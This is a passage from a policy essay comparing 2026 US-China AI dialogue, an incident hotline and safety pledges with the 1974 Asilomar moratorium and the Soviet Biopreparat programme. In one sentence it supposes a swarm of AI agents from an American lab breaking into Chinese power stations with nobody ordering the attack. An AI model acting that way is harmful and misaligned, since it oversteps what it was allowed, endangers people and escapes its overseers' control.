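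Some Chinese developers have also made safety commitments. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, signed an international pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds set in advance. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Moonshot and Z.AI took precautions before they released the weights of their latest models, as the section on open weights described.

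These commitments are about how to handle a dangerous model. None is an offer to go more slowly, and Berkowitz saw no one in China having the "we'd-better-stop moment" that American executives were having. China's national programmes instead encourage companies to put AI into factories, hospitals and schools as fast as they can. A country that is behind also has an obvious interest in asking the leader to be careful. Outsiders can't tell from speeches whether Xi Jinping would accept a limit that also bound Chinese labs, and the United States has not tested this by proposing one.

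### The incident hotline

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the countries had agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the two governments' announcements, which were nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) added that the countries would speed up work on communications for military crises.

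Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of agents from an American lab broke into Chinese power stations, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack and help stop it. But the channel doesn't limit what either side may build or let either side check what the other is training. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

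The Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Amodei also welcomed the dialogue. Before the November round, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing these methods resembles the second of Amodei's levels, although it does not oblige anyone to use them.

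Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump resisted anything broader in Shenzhen, even though the usual American objection to pacing is that China would refuse to take part. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

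A hotline can come before a real limit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both, and each could detect the other's larger explosions from far away. American and Chinese officials began this dialogue in 2026, and neither side can detect a training run as easily as a nuclear explosion.

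### Foreign laboratories in 1974

The American biologists of 1974 also needed cooperation from other countries, and in Western Europe they got it. Besides the French halt, Britain's Medical Research Council told its scientists to postpone the experiments. The council paid for much of the work in Britain's half-dozen leading laboratories, as Fredrickson notes, so its instruction covered most of the people who might have gone ahead. The British government also appointed a committee, which reported in January 1975 that the research was valuable and should continue with precautions.

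European scientists had their own reasons to comply with a request from Americans. Many had trained or worked in American laboratories, and they published in the same journals as Americans. The NIH also gave grants to some European laboratories, including the one François Jacob and Jacques Monod ran in Paris. The European scientists' governments were American allies or friendly neutrals, and none thought a seven-month delay threatened its security.

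Soviet scientists attended Asilomar even though their government had secretly decided, around 1973, to apply the new genetics to weapons. The government set up an organisation called Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company, and in 1974 it founded institutes for bacteria at Obolensk, near Moscow, and for viruses at Koltsovo, in Siberia. One aim was to make the bacteria that cause plague and other diseases resistant to antibiotics. Creating new antibiotic resistance was in the first class of experiments that Berg's committee had asked everyone to defer.

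The Soviet weapons programme probably did not break the moratorium in a way that mattered. Its new institutes were barely under way in late 1974, and Soviet genetics was still recovering from decades of state suppression. Its scientists also relied heavily on published Western research, so a Western halt delayed some of the papers they needed. The programme grew mainly after the moratorium ended, and by the 1980s it employed tens of thousands of people.

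The Soviet delegates had no power to stop any of this, and it is unclear how much they knew. The number of scientists who agreed to the halt is therefore a misleading measure of its reach. The same caution applies to AI. Since 2023, prominent Chinese and Western scientists have met several times and signed joint statements about limits that AI should not cross. The statements are good evidence of what those scientists believe, but a Chinese professor's signature does not commit the Chinese state, just as a Soviet biologist's presence at Asilomar did not commit the Soviet state.

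An agreement among governments would not have ensured restraint either. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the treaty came into force on 26 March 1975, four weeks after the Asilomar conference ended. It banned the development of biological weapons but provided no inspections. The Soviet government broke it from the start, and outsiders had little firm evidence until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the weapons program's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

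A secret AI programme would be easier to find in some ways. The 30,000 chips in the opening section's example would need roughly 40 megawatts of electricity, enough for a town, and most of the world's advanced chips come from a few factories. But Biopreparat's institutes were not hidden, and when British and American inspectors visited some of them in January 1991, their hosts said the equipment was for research on vaccines and other civilian products. A government could similarly say that a data centre was being used to answer customers' questions. To check, inspectors would need access to the chips or the computer records, which neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered the other.

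The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in large AI clusters, so only two governments would have to agree at first. As in the game between firms, having only two players would help, but not if either government believed that a few months' lead in AI could become permanent.

Each country would also suspect the other. Soviet officials told their weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons, although President Nixon had ended that programme in 1969. The US National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. It may have meant only to keep dangerous discoveries from spreading, but Chinese officials could easily suspect a secret weapons programme.
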